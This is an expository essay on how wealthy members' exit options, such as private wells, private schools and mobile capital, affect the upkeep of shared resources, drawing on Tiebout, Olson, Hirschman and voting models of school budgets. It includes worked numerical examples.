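# Exit options of wealthy actors and the upkeep of shared resources

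## What it means to share a resource with someone who can leave

A shared resource is something that several parties use and must together keep in good condition, such as an irrigation canal, a fishery, a public school system or a stable climate. Upkeep is the money, work or restraint this requires. The people who share a resource rarely depend on it equally. A wealthy member can often leave the group or buy a private version of what it provides, while poorer neighbours must rely on the shared one. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied how this difference affects upkeep, first in towns and associations and later in public services, grazing land, fisheries and treaties between states. The question now also applies to companies that develop AI, some of which may be able to move away from a strict government or drop out of a safety agreement.

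### A canal and a private well

Farmers in the dry parts of Tamil Nadu, in southern India, have long stored rainwater in reservoirs called tanks and led it to their fields through channels. The channels fill with silt that somebody has to dig out. Under an old custom called kudimaramat, each family had to send an able-bodied person to do the work. A family that could not spare anyone sent a hired substitute or paid money.

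*Designing Collective Action*, by Lindberg, Rajagopal and colleagues, describes this custom and what the researchers found at one tank in 2005. In the village of Kalladai, nobody had cleaned the canal from the upstream tanks for years. One man waded into the tank to show the researchers how much silt had settled there. The water came up to his navel at a spot where he once couldn't touch the bottom. Yet the fields below the tank were green, and pump houses stood all over them. Farmers had sunk wells with their own or borrowed money. The researchers judged that farmers with wells had lost much of their interest in the tank because their water problem was already solved.

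The tank's decline was probably both a cause and an effect of farmers' move to private wells. Farmers dug wells partly because the tank had become unreliable, a problem that three years of poor rain had made worse. In the dry villages of the study, the number of wells rose from 750 in 1980 to 1,477 in 2005, while the tanks' share of the irrigated area fell from 19 to 5 per cent. Only people with high incomes can afford to build a private well in Tamil Nadu, according to a discussion paper by Kei Kajisa of the International Rice Research Institute, summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2012).

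Something similar happened in Balochistan, a dry province of Pakistan, where the shared resource was the karez, a chain of wells connected by an underground tunnel 500 to 3,000 metres long. Each shareholder took the full flow for a fixed time and paid for repairs in proportion to their share. According to Jamali and Hufty (2011), in *Transformation or degradation*, a private tubewell (a deep bore with a motor pump) cost about US$25,000, a figure taken from earlier work by van Steenbergen and Oliemans. The buyers were mostly wealthy shareholders, and the remaining shareholders could not afford to maintain the karez.

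The well in these cases is a private substitute, a good that a party buys for itself in place of the shared one. Exit means leaving a group, service, place or agreement instead of trying to change it, and a party's exit option is what it would get if it left. *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, 2002) uses "exit option" mainly for earnings outside the commons (the resource that a community uses jointly), such as wages from a job in town. It also counts access to another source of irrigation water, which lets a farmer leave the canal group and keep farming.

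Under the participation condition, a party has reason to stay only if staying and cooperating brings at least as much as its best alternative. If the canal adds *v* to a farmer's harvest, her part of the upkeep costs *c*, and her exit option is worth *w*, the condition is *v* − *c* ≥ *w*. If she has no other water or work, *w* is zero and any gain is enough to keep her in. A farmer who can afford a well has a higher *w*, even if the canal has not changed.

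### Four acts that look alike

When a family misses canal cleaning day, a head count doesn't show why. The family may be free riding, which means benefiting from the resource without contributing. It may have moved away or dug a well. Or it may be staying home for the day in protest and threatening to leave for good.

| Act | Does the actor still pay? | Does the actor still benefit? | Does the actor still affect the others? |
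|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | No, or too little | Yes | Yes: the others carry the cost, and the free rider may use up part of the resource |
| Leaving for another place | No | No, unless benefits spill over to the new place | Mainly through the lost contribution |
| Replacing the shared good privately | Taxes usually continue; voluntary work usually stops | Partly or not at all | Yes: the actor still lives there, may draw on the same source and may still vote on the budget |
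| Threatening to leave | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes: the others may offer better terms |

A free rider on a shared canal still needs the canal to keep working, which gives the neighbours some leverage. The free rider loses too if the canal fails, and the neighbours can fine anyone who still takes water from it. If a family has moved to the city, it no longer needs the canal and the neighbours can't fine the family.

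Dowding and John, who study British public services, distinguish three kinds of exit in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*. A household may move out of the area that a provider serves, switch from the public provider to a private one, or switch between public providers. The distinction affects funding, because parents who move to another district pay their local taxes there, while parents who stay and send their child to a private school generally go on paying taxes towards the public one.

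Leaving is less clear-cut with water, because a private well can draw on the same source as the shared system. The wells at Kalladai draw on groundwater that seeps down from the tank, so an owner who skips the cleaning no longer needs the tank's surface water but still free rides on its seepage. In Balochistan, the new pumps lowered the water table on which the karez depended. These farmers had stopped helping with the cleaning, but their water use still affected their neighbours.

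Unlike the other acts, a threat to leave comes before anything has changed. The member still pays and uses the resource, but asks for something in exchange for staying, perhaps a smaller share of the cost or a change in the rules. The other members have reason to agree only if they believe the member would do better by leaving than by staying on the present terms. The force of the threat therefore depends on the participation condition, even if nobody ever leaves.

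### Tiebout: moving as a way to choose

Economists of the 1950s worried more about free riders than about people who leave. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave argued that no ordinary market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods, which people enjoy in common. If people expect to be taxed more when they say they want a park more, they do best to understate how much they want it and use the park anyway.

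Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that households reveal what they want from local governments, though not from national ones, by choosing where to live. A household choosing between suburbs can compare their schools, beaches, roads and police, and the taxes that pay for them, and move to the town whose package suits it best. Tiebout compared this to a shopping trip in which the consumer walks to a community where the prices, meaning the taxes, are already set.

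In Tiebout's model, leaving is healthy. Residents who move to the suburbs for better schools are partly reacting against what the city offers, and a city manager whose costs are higher than those of similar towns will soon be out of a job. Tiebout concluded that policies that help people move and learn what each town provides improve the allocation of public spending.

Tiebout set out seven assumptions that his argument needs. The first five are that people are fully mobile, that they know what every town spends and charges, that they have many towns to choose from, that jobs don't tie them to a place (he suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends), and that one town's services don't help or harm its neighbours. The sixth is that each town has a best size, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something in it is fixed. In his example, if 13,000 residents with given tastes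 require 500 yards of beach, a town with 600 yards cannot serve twice as many people equally well. The seventh is that towns below their best size try to attract residents, towns above it do the opposite, and towns at their best size try to keep their population constant.

Tiebout granted that real people are neither perfectly mobile nor perfectly informed, but he treated the cost of moving as a friction like those in private markets and warned against making too much of it. For the upkeep of a shared resource, though, this friction seems to be most of the problem. In his model, the cost per head rises when a town shrinks below its best size, but the remaining residents can move too. Suppose instead that the richer half of the town can move, while jobs and rents hold the poorer half in place. When the richer residents leave, the poorer ones face the higher cost per head and cannot escape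 it by moving. Tiebout did not consider this case, since his residents differ in their tastes and their wealth does not affect whether they can move. Albert Hirschman took it up in 1970, worrying, as Dowding and John summarise it, that alert users leave and inert ones stay behind with the poor service.

### Olson: the large member who pays

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) asked when the members of a group will pay for a collective good, which is something they all want and nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest once one member has it. He expected nobody to pay without compulsion or some separate reward in a large group, where a single contribution makes no noticeable difference. He was more hopeful about small groups, especially those with very unequal members. The owner of vast estates saves more from a cut in property taxes than the owner of a cottage, and may save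 enough to justify campaigning alone for the cut.

In Olson's test, *V* is the value of the good to the whole group, *C* is its total cost, and *F* is the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains from paying the total cost alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

In a simple example, a canal serves one large farmer and ten small ones. A yearly cleaning costs 100 and adds 300 to the group's harvests. The large farmer gets half of this, 150, and each small farmer gets 15. *C*/*V* is one third and the large farmer's *F* is one half, so she pays for the cleaning herself and still gains 50. No small farmer would spend 100 to gain 15, and once the canal is clean none of them has a reason to help. Olson described this as a tendency for "exploitation" of the great by the small, although he regretted the word's moral overtones.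 Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson use "Olson effect" for the general idea that inequality can favour the provision of a collective good in this way.

Even so, the canal gets less care than it should. If a second cleaning cost 40 and added another 60 to the harvests, the group as a whole would gain from it. But the large farmer would receive only 30 of the 60, so she would not pay for it.

Olson thought a large member's threat to stop contributing unless the others paid would rarely be credible, because the large member suffers most when the good disappears. Here she would lose 50 and each small farmer would lose 15. He made a related point about medium-sized groups. If one member stops paying, the cost rises for the others, they may stop as well, and the good may vanish. A member who foresees this might keep paying, since going without the good would be worse. Both arguments assume that a member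 who stops supporting the good then has to do without it.

A well removes that assumption. Suppose that a well would cost the large farmer 120 a year with electricity at full price. She would rather spend 100 on the canal, and she stays. Then the state makes electricity for pumps free, as Tamil Nadu did, and the yearly cost of the well falls to 80. The well supplies the same water, worth 150 to her, so leaving brings her 70 and staying brings her 50. The participation condition fails and she goes. The small farmers can buy the same well on the same terms, but none of them would pay 80 to gain 15, and their exit option is still worth nothing. (Later models of fisheries drop this simplification, and in some of them it is the poorer users who stop conserving.)

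Olson expected her to pay because she had a large stake, but that reason no longer holds when she has a perfect substitute. She gets the 150 either way, so she only has to compare a cost of 100 with a cost of 80. If anything, her stake now makes her less likely to pay for the canal, because it makes a well worth buying.

The canal is worth 150 a year to the ten remaining farmers and still costs 100 to clean, so as a group they should keep it open. But each receives a tenth of the benefit, and by Olson's test a farmer would now need to receive two thirds for cleaning it alone to be worthwhile, so nobody will. They would have to agree to pay 10 each, collect the money, and deal with anyone who didn't pay, whereas before they had needed no organisation.

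The small farmers might do better to keep her in. She will stay if her share of the bill falls to 80, which requires a payment of 2 from each of them. Her threat to leave is now credible, and she can hold out for more than 2 because they would have to pay 10 each to clean the canal without her. The amount they settle on between those figures depends on bargaining and on how good her substitute is. A well that relies on seepage from the shared water, like those at Kalladai, may yield less as silt builds up. That ought to give its owner some reason to help with the cleaning again, though at Kalladai it had not done so by 2005.

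## Hirschman in 1970: the members who leave first and the complaints that leave with them

In the 1960s, Nigeria's state railway was losing freight to lorries, including peanuts, a bulky crop grown in the north, some 800 miles from the ports, that should have been ideal cargo for a train. Albert Hirschman, an economist who studied development projects, found local reasons for the lorries' success, but he had more trouble explaining why the railway did so little about its obvious faults. Economists generally expect a provider to improve when it loses customers, and the railway had been losing them for years.

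Hirschman came to think that the lorries were helping to keep the railway bad. A shipper whose peanuts sat in a siding could send the next load by road, which was much easier than campaigning to reform a public corporation. The railway lost the fee, but its managers could count on the treasury to cover the loss. Angry shippers with no other route to the sea would have worried the managers more, but there were few of them because most could use lorries. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of this puzzle.

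### Why the most demanding users leave first

Hirschman began the book by assuming that every firm, school or government sometimes lets its standards slip, often for reasons it could fix if somebody made it notice. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or try to improve things from inside by complaining, voting, lobbying or bargaining, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists voice. Hirschman asked what happens to one when the other becomes easier.

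When a shop raises its price, the first customers to leave are usually those who barely thought the product worth buying. A fall in quality can reverse this order, because people who care a great deal about quality lose the most from it. If something better is on sale at a higher price, they are also the first to find it worth the money.

Suppose a free public school has a quality rating of 8 out of 10, and a nearby private school rates 10 and charges $3,000 a year. Two families use the public school. One would pay $1,000 a year for each extra point of quality, and the other would pay $300. At first both stay, because the private school's two extra points are worth $2,000 to the first family and $600 to the second. Then the public school slips to 6. The first family leaves, because the private school's advantage is now four points, worth $4,000 to them. The second family values those four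 points at $1,200, so they stay, and they would stay even if the public school sank to 1.

The first family also had more reason to complain. The decline cost it $2,000 a year, compared with $600 for the other family, so it was more likely to go to the school board. Hirschman accepted that departures like this might push the school to improve somewhat, but he thought the loss of those parents mattered much more.

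Hirschman's argument concerns how much people care about quality, but the same arithmetic applies to how much they can pay. The second family may care about schooling as much as the first but have less money. When the substitute is expensive, the people who leave first will tend to be demanding and well off, and both traits are useful in a campaign.

Demanding families leave first only when the alternative is better and more expensive. If the only other school were cheaper and worse, they would be the last to go. Hirschman argued that these parents leave a declining public school for a better one, but stay and fight when an expensive private school declines because they have nowhere better to send their children. He therefore expected quality to hold up well at the top and badly in the middle and below, and the gap between them to widen.

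### Complaints that a provider is glad to lose

Hirschman worried about what he called lazy monopolies, whose managers want a quiet life. They concerned him more than monopolies that squeeze their customers for profit, which economists usually worry about. One of his examples is an unreliable electricity company in a poor country. The customers who mind the blackouts most eventually move away or install their own generators. The company loses some income, but it also loses the customers who complained most, and the rest go on paying for bad service.

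A little competition can suit such a company better than none, because some of its critics leave while enough customers stay to keep it in business. Hirschman suggested that the managers of a lazy monopoly may even have an interest in keeping a limited exit open for the customers who complain most effectively. The generator has much the same effect here as the private wells at Kalladai, whose owners had stopped caring much about the silt in the tank.

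Hirschman called the attachment that makes members stay longer than they would by calculation alone, in the hope that somebody will fix the problems, "loyalty". The delay leaves time for voice. If affection for the local school keeps the first family there for another two years, the school board keeps hearing its complaints during that time. Hirschman thought loyalty did the most good where a similar alternative was nearby, because little else would keep people from leaving. Unconditional loyalty does less good, since managers can safely ignore a member who will never leave.

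Hirschman also argues that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. Being able to leave therefore makes people less willing to use voice but more effective when they do. The book gives no formula for which effect is stronger.

Brian Barry, a political philosopher, complained in 1974 that Hirschman used loyalty to patch up whatever exit and voice could not explain. Barry also pointed out that people make two separate choices, whether to stay and whether to speak. They can protest on their way out, or stay and say nothing while the organisation declines. In a later survey, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had been unfair to voice by assuming that it takes effort and that exit generally does not. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes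 want to protest and do not mind the effort.

### Wealth that can cross a border

The book says little about the state, a gap Hirschman (1978) set out to fill in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. One form of exit he examined there is capital flight, which is far easier for the rich than for the poor.

Eighteenth-century writers had noticed that wealth was becoming harder for rulers to seize. A king could always find an estate, but he could not easily find a bill of exchange, a written order to pay that a merchant could send abroad without leaving a trace. Montesquieu thought this had forced rulers to govern more wisely, since sudden seizures no longer worked. Adam Smith observed that a landowner belongs to the country where the land lies, whereas the owner of movable capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and will leave a country that taxes or questions him too hard. Smith also saw that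 people whose work depended on that capital would lose it when the owner moved the capital away.

By the 1970s, Hirschman found the hopeful version hard to believe. Capital sometimes fled capricious rulers, but it often fled governments that planned to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains of growth more evenly. Even the threat of flight made such reforms more expensive and could stop them altogether. Exit had restrained kings, and now it could restrain reforming governments too. Some AI firms today similarly tell governments that they may relocate.

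In Hirschman's account, owners of capital in the largest and most powerful states have no better place to go, so they turn to voice, trying to shape public opinion and policy, and they put up with some reform. His examples were Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States. In a small country the owners can leave, and he thought this might help explain why many poorer states had combined weak support for capitalism with repeated failures to reform it. He admitted that the explanation did not fit an important group of small countries.

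Those countries seem to have found ways to keep people in, and Hirschman described several. Ireland was losing about 15 residents per thousand each year in the late 1950s, and in 1958 it adopted a national economic plan meant to stop the outflow. Emigration then fell considerably, though Hirschman left open whether the plan caused the drop, because Britain, where most of the emigrants went, was running into trouble. East Germany lost people on a similar scale and built the Berlin Wall. A gentler method is to offer shared goods that citizens cannot buy for themselves, such as peace, civil liberties or a fairly equal society. He added, half seriously, that people enjoy knowing their way around their own country's oddities and cannot take that knowledge abroad.

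Bates and Lien (1985) turned the point about movable wealth into a model in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In the model, a government that needs revenue may benefit from bargaining with the people it wants to tax, giving them influence over policy so that they are more willing to pay. The more mobile their assets, the better the terms they can get.

Suppose a ruler taxes land worth 100 and trade worth 100. A 40 per cent tax on land brings in 40, because the land cannot move. The same tax on trade drives half the merchants abroad and brings in only 20. At 25 per cent, only a tenth leave, and the ruler collects 22.5. Now suppose the merchants badly want the ruler to end a war, and all of them would stay and pay 30 per cent if he did. Making peace would then raise his revenue from trade to 30, a gain of 7.5. The landowners may want peace just as much, but they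 have nothing comparable to offer, because he collects 40 from them whether or not he ends the war.

Bates and Lien were thinking of the rise of parliaments in western Europe, and they saw both the origins and the limits of democracy in their model. A group gains control over policy because it could move its assets out of the ruler's reach, so a government may start listening to merchants but keep ignoring everyone else.

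Boucoyannis (2015) disputes this history in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, finding that the medieval English crown was strong before it had a parliament. The king summoned great nobles because they held their land from him, and he could penalise them if they stayed away. He ordered towns and counties to send representatives with the power to bind their communities. The nobles had good reason to organise inside parliament because the crown was already taxing them effectively. On the Continent, where rulers could not compel their nobles and bargained with towns and localities instead, representative assemblies tended to wither. Boucoyannis allows that bargaining mattered once the institution existed.

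The reasoning about mobile assets still explains why rulers go easy on people who can leave, but it explains less well how a lasting shared institution comes about. On Boucoyannis's evidence, parliament became established in England because its most powerful members could not avoid attending its meetings or paying taxes.

### A game of leaving and complaining

Hirschman never stated exactly when a complaint will work. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) specified the conditions in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, using a game between a citizen and a government. The game fits a parent and a public school equally well.

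The school has just cut something worth 1 to the parent, say a music programme, and kept the money. The parent can leave, stay and say nothing, or complain. If she complains, the school either restores the programme or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again whether to leave. *E* is what she gets by leaving, compared with staying and accepting the cut. *L*, the value to the school of keeping her, and *c*, the cost of complaining, are both greater than zero.

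| What happens | Parent gets | School gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the school restores the programme | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the school ignores her and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, the school ignores her and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

We solve the game by starting at the end. A parent whose complaint has failed will leave only if *E* is greater than 0, that is, if the participation condition no longer holds on the new terms. If *E* is zero or less, the school knows she will stay whatever it does, so it keeps both the money and the parent. She foresees this and does not complain.

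If *E* is greater than 0, the parent leaves when the school ignores her. The school therefore gives in only if the *L* it would lose is greater than the 1 it saves by ignoring her. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent if its *L* is greater than 1, and autonomous if it is 1 or less. A parent who faces an autonomous school leaves without complaining, since complaining would lower her payoff by *c* and change nothing. A lazy monopoly is an extreme case of this. If the school's budget stays the same without her and the head teacher finds her tiresome, *L* is close to zero.

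Even a dependent school may never hear from her, because a successful complaint brings her 1 − *c* and she prefers to leave if *E* is greater than that. Voice therefore works only when *L* is greater than 1 and *E* is above 0 but no higher than 1 − *c*.

Let *c* be 0.2 and *L* be 2. A parent whose *E* is −0.3 would be worse off leaving, so she keeps quiet. One whose *E* is 0.5 complains, gets the programme back and ends up with 0.8. One whose *E* is 0.9 leaves without complaining, because complaining would get her only 0.8. The school would have restored the programme for her too, since keeping her is worth 2 to it and losing her leaves it with 1. Clark and colleagues call it tragic when wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform choose a private one instead.

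The two halves of Hirschman's argument thus apply at different values of the exit option, *E*. As *E* rises above zero, the parent can threaten to leave, so her complaints start to work. If it rises far enough, she leaves instead of complaining.

Clark and colleagues then let the government decide whether to make the cut. A dependent government leaves alone anyone who can credibly threaten to leave, because it foresees the outcome. The most powerful people therefore do not need to complain. Their example is the Wallenberg family, who controlled about 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, knowing that the family could take its money abroad. A researcher who measured influence by counting protests or lobbying visits would miss the family's influence.

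In the version for taxes, the outcome also depends on the government's patience. An owner of movable capital takes a year to leave, so a government that raises the rate collects the higher tax once and then nothing. If the low rate is 20 per cent and the high rate is 50, the government does at least as well with the low rate when it values revenue next year at 60 per cent or more of the same amount this year. In general, this fraction must be at least 1 minus the low rate divided by the high rate. A government that needs cash quickly may therefore drive away wealth it will need later.

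In this game, people who cannot leave can still get results if nobody knows they are stuck. Suppose the school thinks there is a probability *p* that a complaining parent would leave. Giving in brings the school *L*. Ignoring her brings it 1 for certain and another *L* if she stays, or 1 + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The school gives in if *pL* is at least 1, so if *L* is 2, a 50% chance of her leaving is enough. Poorer parents can therefore get results by complaining alongside richer ones who might leave. Once the richer parents have left, *p* falls to zero for everyone who remains, and their complaints lose force even if they are as loud as before.

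The game does not model who else benefits when the school gives in. Restoring the music programme gives every child music, while finding one child a place in a selective class helps only that family. Clark and colleagues note that responsiveness is not good in itself, since the citizen may have been demanding an unfair advantage. A wealthy member's threat to leave helps the other users of a shared resource only if she wants something they share, and a provider that can satisfy her separately will often find that cheaper.

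*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to this model, challenges the assumption that a group has already solved the problem of organising itself. It argues that being unable to leave can bring people together. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can do without water or find it cheaper elsewhere, so each person's best hope is to join the others in protest. Neighbours who expect to stay also build ties that make organising easier. On this view, people have power when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible, and are weakest in between.

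That is closer to Hirschman's railway than the game is. He imagined shippers who had no lorries and therefore no exit, and he expected managers to fear them, whereas managers in the game would ignore them. The difference is whether voice can hurt the provider directly, through strikes, votes or riots, or only by leading to a departure. In a democracy it plainly can do both. But a crowd needs organisers, and if the people with the money, time and confidence to organise are the ones with a way out, those who remain may have every reason to act together but nobody to organise them.

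### What people do when they can leave

The evidence on whether an exit raises or lowers voice is mixed. Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed the first thirty years of research and called the results "somewhat disappointing". They thought Hirschman's scheme was less simple than it looked. A study that lumps together the different kinds of exit, or of voice, may find no relationship even if each kind of exit is clearly related to each kind of voice.

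Mass emigration seems to have reduced political unrest in Italy. A study that Hirschman cites found that in the decade before the First World War, emigration was high where the socialist vote was low, and vice versa. Many of the emigrants were likely troublemakers. Yet during the same century, many European states that were losing people also extended the right to vote. Hirschman suggested that governments may have felt safer doing so because so many discontented people had left, in which case emigration weakened militant voice but helped people gain a peaceful voice through voting.

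Discrimination kept many black families in American cities from moving to areas they could have afforded. In 1972, John Orbell and Toru Uno used surveys to compare how residents responded to neighbourhood problems. Black residents were more likely to turn to political action than white residents of similar status. This fits the idea that people use voice more when they cannot easily leave, although the two groups differed in other ways that could also have mattered.

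East Germany is the best case for the opposite effect. Its citizens had seemed quiet for decades. In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to the West, and by the autumn large crowds were marching in Leipzig and East Berlin. Clark and colleagues think these events fit their game. In their view, people had been silent because they could not leave, and the government turned out to depend on them.

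Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim studied the same events county by county in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003). Protest rose with emigration up to a point and fell beyond it. Some departures showed people how widespread the discontent was, but where too many people left, protest lost the friendships and contacts it depended on. This fits both of Hirschman's effects and suggests that which one is stronger depends on how many people leave. The evidence comes from a collapsing dictatorship, though, so it would be rash to use it to estimate how many families a school can lose before its parents' association falls apart.

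### Can leaving discipline a school?

Supporters of school choice see departures much more favourably. Milton Friedman, the economist who popularised school vouchers, thought that parents could express their views directly by moving their children to another school, instead of struggling through political channels. Hirschman replied that somebody less well trained in economics might think the direct way to express a view was to express it. But Friedman's side has a serious point, because a public school that keeps its pupils whatever it does has little reason to improve, and a parent may campaign for years while her child grows up.

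Hirschman's theory allows for this. He thought exit worked well for a firm with a mixture of alert and sluggish customers, because the alert ones warn the firm by leaving and the sluggish ones keep it in business while it fixes the fault. He doubted that such departures had much effect on public bodies. In the terms of the game, vouchers could raise *L*. If money follows each pupil, a school that could once ignore a departure now loses money by it, and a complaint backed by a threat to leave may start to work.

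From 1981, Chile offered vouchers nationwide to any pupil who wanted to attend a private school, and more than a thousand new private schools opened. In *The effects of generalized school choice on achievement and stratification* (2006), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola compared about 150 municipalities and found no evidence that average results improved more where private schooling had grown more. They did find that the best pupils in public schools had left for private ones, the pattern Hirschman feared.

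Results were better in Florida, where a state scholarship scheme helped children from low-income families attend private schools. In *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (2023), David Figlio, Cassandra Hart and Krzysztof Karbownik followed the children who stayed in public schools. As the scheme grew, test scores rose and absences and suspensions fell in the schools that had more private alternatives nearby before it began. Children from poorer families gained the most.

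So departures can improve a school for those who stay, and Hirschman was probably too pessimistic about that. Chile offered the new exit option to every family, including those already well placed to use it, and private schools there could choose among applicants. Florida offered it to families who had mostly lacked one. This difference may explain some of the gap in results, but the two school systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it does.

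Exit can also discipline a provider only if the provider is able to recover. A school that loses a tenth of its pupils still has to heat the building, and the families who left may vote for a smaller school budget. The head teacher can see from the empty desks that something is wrong, but she has to ask parents what it is, and those who could have told her the most may already have left.

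## Models from the 1970s to the 2000s: the rich buy privately and vote on the public budget

Parents who move a child to a private school stop complaining to the public one, as Hirschman feared, but they usually keep paying tax for it. Unlike a farmer who stops cleaning a shared canal, they still contribute to its upkeep, and if the budget stays the same, there is more money for each remaining child. But these parents can still vote, and they have little reason to support spending on a school they no longer use. From the 1970s on, economists built models to work out which effect is larger.

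A hypothetical town has three families, each with one child, and their incomes are 20, 60 and 120. A 10 per cent income tax raises 20, or 6.67 per child if all three attend the public school. If the richest family sends its child to a private school and still pays the tax, the other two children get 10 each. If the town then votes to cut the tax to 4 per cent, it raises only 8, and the two children get 4 each, less than they got when all three attended.

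Spending per user is *tY*/*n*, where *t* is the tax rate, *Y* the town's total income and *n* the number of users. Here *n* has fallen by a third, so the remaining children gain as long as the tax rate falls by less than a third, staying above 6.67 per cent.

The richest family needs one ally to cut the tax, and it is not obvious which family would join it. Its departure has made schooling cheaper for the others. One more unit of spending per child used to cost the middle family 0.90 in tax and the poorest family 0.30, but now costs them 0.60 and 0.20. Cutting the tax from 10 to 4 per cent would save the poorest family 1.20 but reduce spending on its child's schooling by 6.

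### Why the vote may have no winner

Economists often predict the result of a vote on a tax by finding the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourite tax rate. This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite rate then beats any other rate in a head-to-head majority vote.

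Stiglitz (1974), in *The demand for education in public and private school systems*, found that this condition fails when households can pay for a private school instead of using the public one. Suppose the richest family in the town insists on schooling worth 16. With no tax, it pays 16 in private school fees and keeps 104. With a 10 per cent tax, it pays 12 in tax and 16 in fees and keeps 92, and with a 20 per cent tax it keeps 80. At 24 per cent, the tax raises 48, enough to spend 16 on each of the three children, so the family switches to the public school, stops paying fees and keeps 91.20. Above 24 per cent, it keeps less as the tax rises.

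The household's preferences therefore peak at two tax rates, zero and 24 per cent. It most dislikes rates just below 24 per cent, because at those rates it pays for a fairly good public school that is still not good enough for its own child.

When some voters' preferences have two peaks, a majority vote may have no stable winner. Suppose the rich prefer a small school budget, then a large one, then a medium one. The middle class prefers large, then medium, then small. The poor prefer medium, then small, and rank large last because they can't afford the taxes for it. If the groups are equal in size, a majority will prefer some other budget to whichever one the town adopts, since medium beats small, large beats medium, and small beats large.

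### Besley and Coate: the poor gain when the rich leave

In *Public provision of private goods and the redistribution of income*, Besley and Coate (1991) left voting out of their model and asked what a government could achieve by choosing the quality of a public service. The model has two classes, rich and poor, with the same tastes. Everyone pays the same amount of tax, whatever their income. A child can attend only one school, so parents cannot supplement public schooling with private schooling, and people want better schooling as they get richer.

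A flat tax can help the poor if the rich don't use the service it funds. Suppose a town has six poor families and four rich ones, each with one child, and public school costs 10 per child. If all ten families use it, each pays 10 and gets schooling worth 10, so no money moves between them. If the four rich families go private, the school costs only 60 in total and each family's tax falls to 6. The poor families then get schooling worth 10 for 6, and the rich families pay the difference without the town having to check anyone's income.

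In this model, redistribution happens only because the rich leave the public school, so the school must be good enough for the poor but not for the rich. Gahvari and de Mattos (2004), in *Conditional cash transfers, public provision of private goods, and income redistribution*, show that if the rich are only slightly richer than the poor, a school mediocre enough to deter the rich may leave the poor worse off than having no public school. They also point out that even when the scheme works, the poor receive their help as schooling when they might have preferred part of it in cash. They suggest attaching a cash payment or a charge to the use of the service. Brazil's Bolsa-Escola programme did something similar by paying families a monthly stipend for each child at a public school.

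The scheme gives a government that cares about the poor a reason to keep the school from becoming good enough to bring the rich back, because the rich would then take up their share of the spending. In this model, however, the government does not have to win a vote, and the rich cannot cut the tax.

### Ends against the middle

In the model in *Ends against the middle* (Epple and Romano, 1996), voters set the public school budget by majority rule, a school's quality equals its spending per pupil, and families above a certain income choose private schools. In the later version in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers* (Epple and Romano, 2012), a single-rate income tax pays for the public school.

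Among families who use the public school, income has two opposing effects on the tax rate they prefer. A richer family wants better schooling, but it also pays more than a poorer one for each improvement, because the tax takes the same percentage of a larger income. If the second effect is stronger, the preferred tax rate falls steadily as income rises, and the private-school families at the top want as little tax as possible. The family with the median income then decides the vote, because half of the other voters want a higher tax and half want a lower one.

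If the first effect is stronger, the preferred tax rate rises with income until families start to choose private school, and then drops. The poorest families want a low tax because they need the cash for other things, and the richest because they don't use the public school. Together they oppose middle-income families, who use the public school and would pay more tax for a better one.

The deciding voter is then poorer than the median. If a small tax rise is to fall just short of a majority, and a small cut too, exactly half the voters must want the rise. These are the voters between the deciding family and the income at which families leave. If *F* gives the share of voters below any income, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the deciding family's income and *y*<sub>T</sub> is the income at which families go private, the condition is

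*F*(*y*<sub>T</sub>) − *F*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) = ½.

If the richest 10 per cent use private schools, they and the poorest 40 per cent want less public spending on schools, while families between the 40th and 90th income percentiles want more. The two sides are equal in size, so the family at the 40th percentile decides. If 20 per cent go private, the deciding family is at the 30th percentile. This even split prevents only small changes in the tax from winning a majority. A large change might still win, since some voters' preferences have a second peak far from the current rate, so the model does not guarantee a stable result.

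Epple and Romano cite evidence that richer users of public schools do want to spend more on them. It is harder to believe that the poor would side with the rich, at least for large cuts. In the three-family town, the poorest family would have to value 1.20 in cash above 6 in schooling. A family that can barely buy food might make that choice, and so might one that thinks the school wastes its money. The coalition seems more likely to block an expensive improvement than to make deep cuts to an ordinary school, and more likely to form where the poor pay a larger share of the tax than they do in this example.

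Glomm and Ravikumar (1998), in *Opting out of publicly provided services*, returned to the problem of votes without a winner. Households in their model differ in income, an income tax funds a free public service, and anyone can buy a private one instead. The private option makes voting less predictable, but they found conditions under which one tax rate still beats all the others, even though some households' preferences over tax rates have two peaks. In a closely related model, the median household decides because everyone richer wants a lower tax and everyone poorer wants a higher one.

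### Fewer pupils, a smaller budget and more money for each

In *To Segregate or to Integrate* (de la Croix and Doepke, 2009), whether the children who stay in public schools get more money or less depends on who has political power.

In the model, parents choose how many children to have and whether to use the public school, and then the town votes on the school budget. Two assumptions keep total taxable income the same however many families leave the public school: parents who pay school fees have fewer children, and they can deduct the fees from their taxable income. Two parties compete for voters who also care about other issues, so each party can gain a few votes by pleasing any group a little more. No single voter decides the outcome, and in a full democracy every family's interests carry equal weight.

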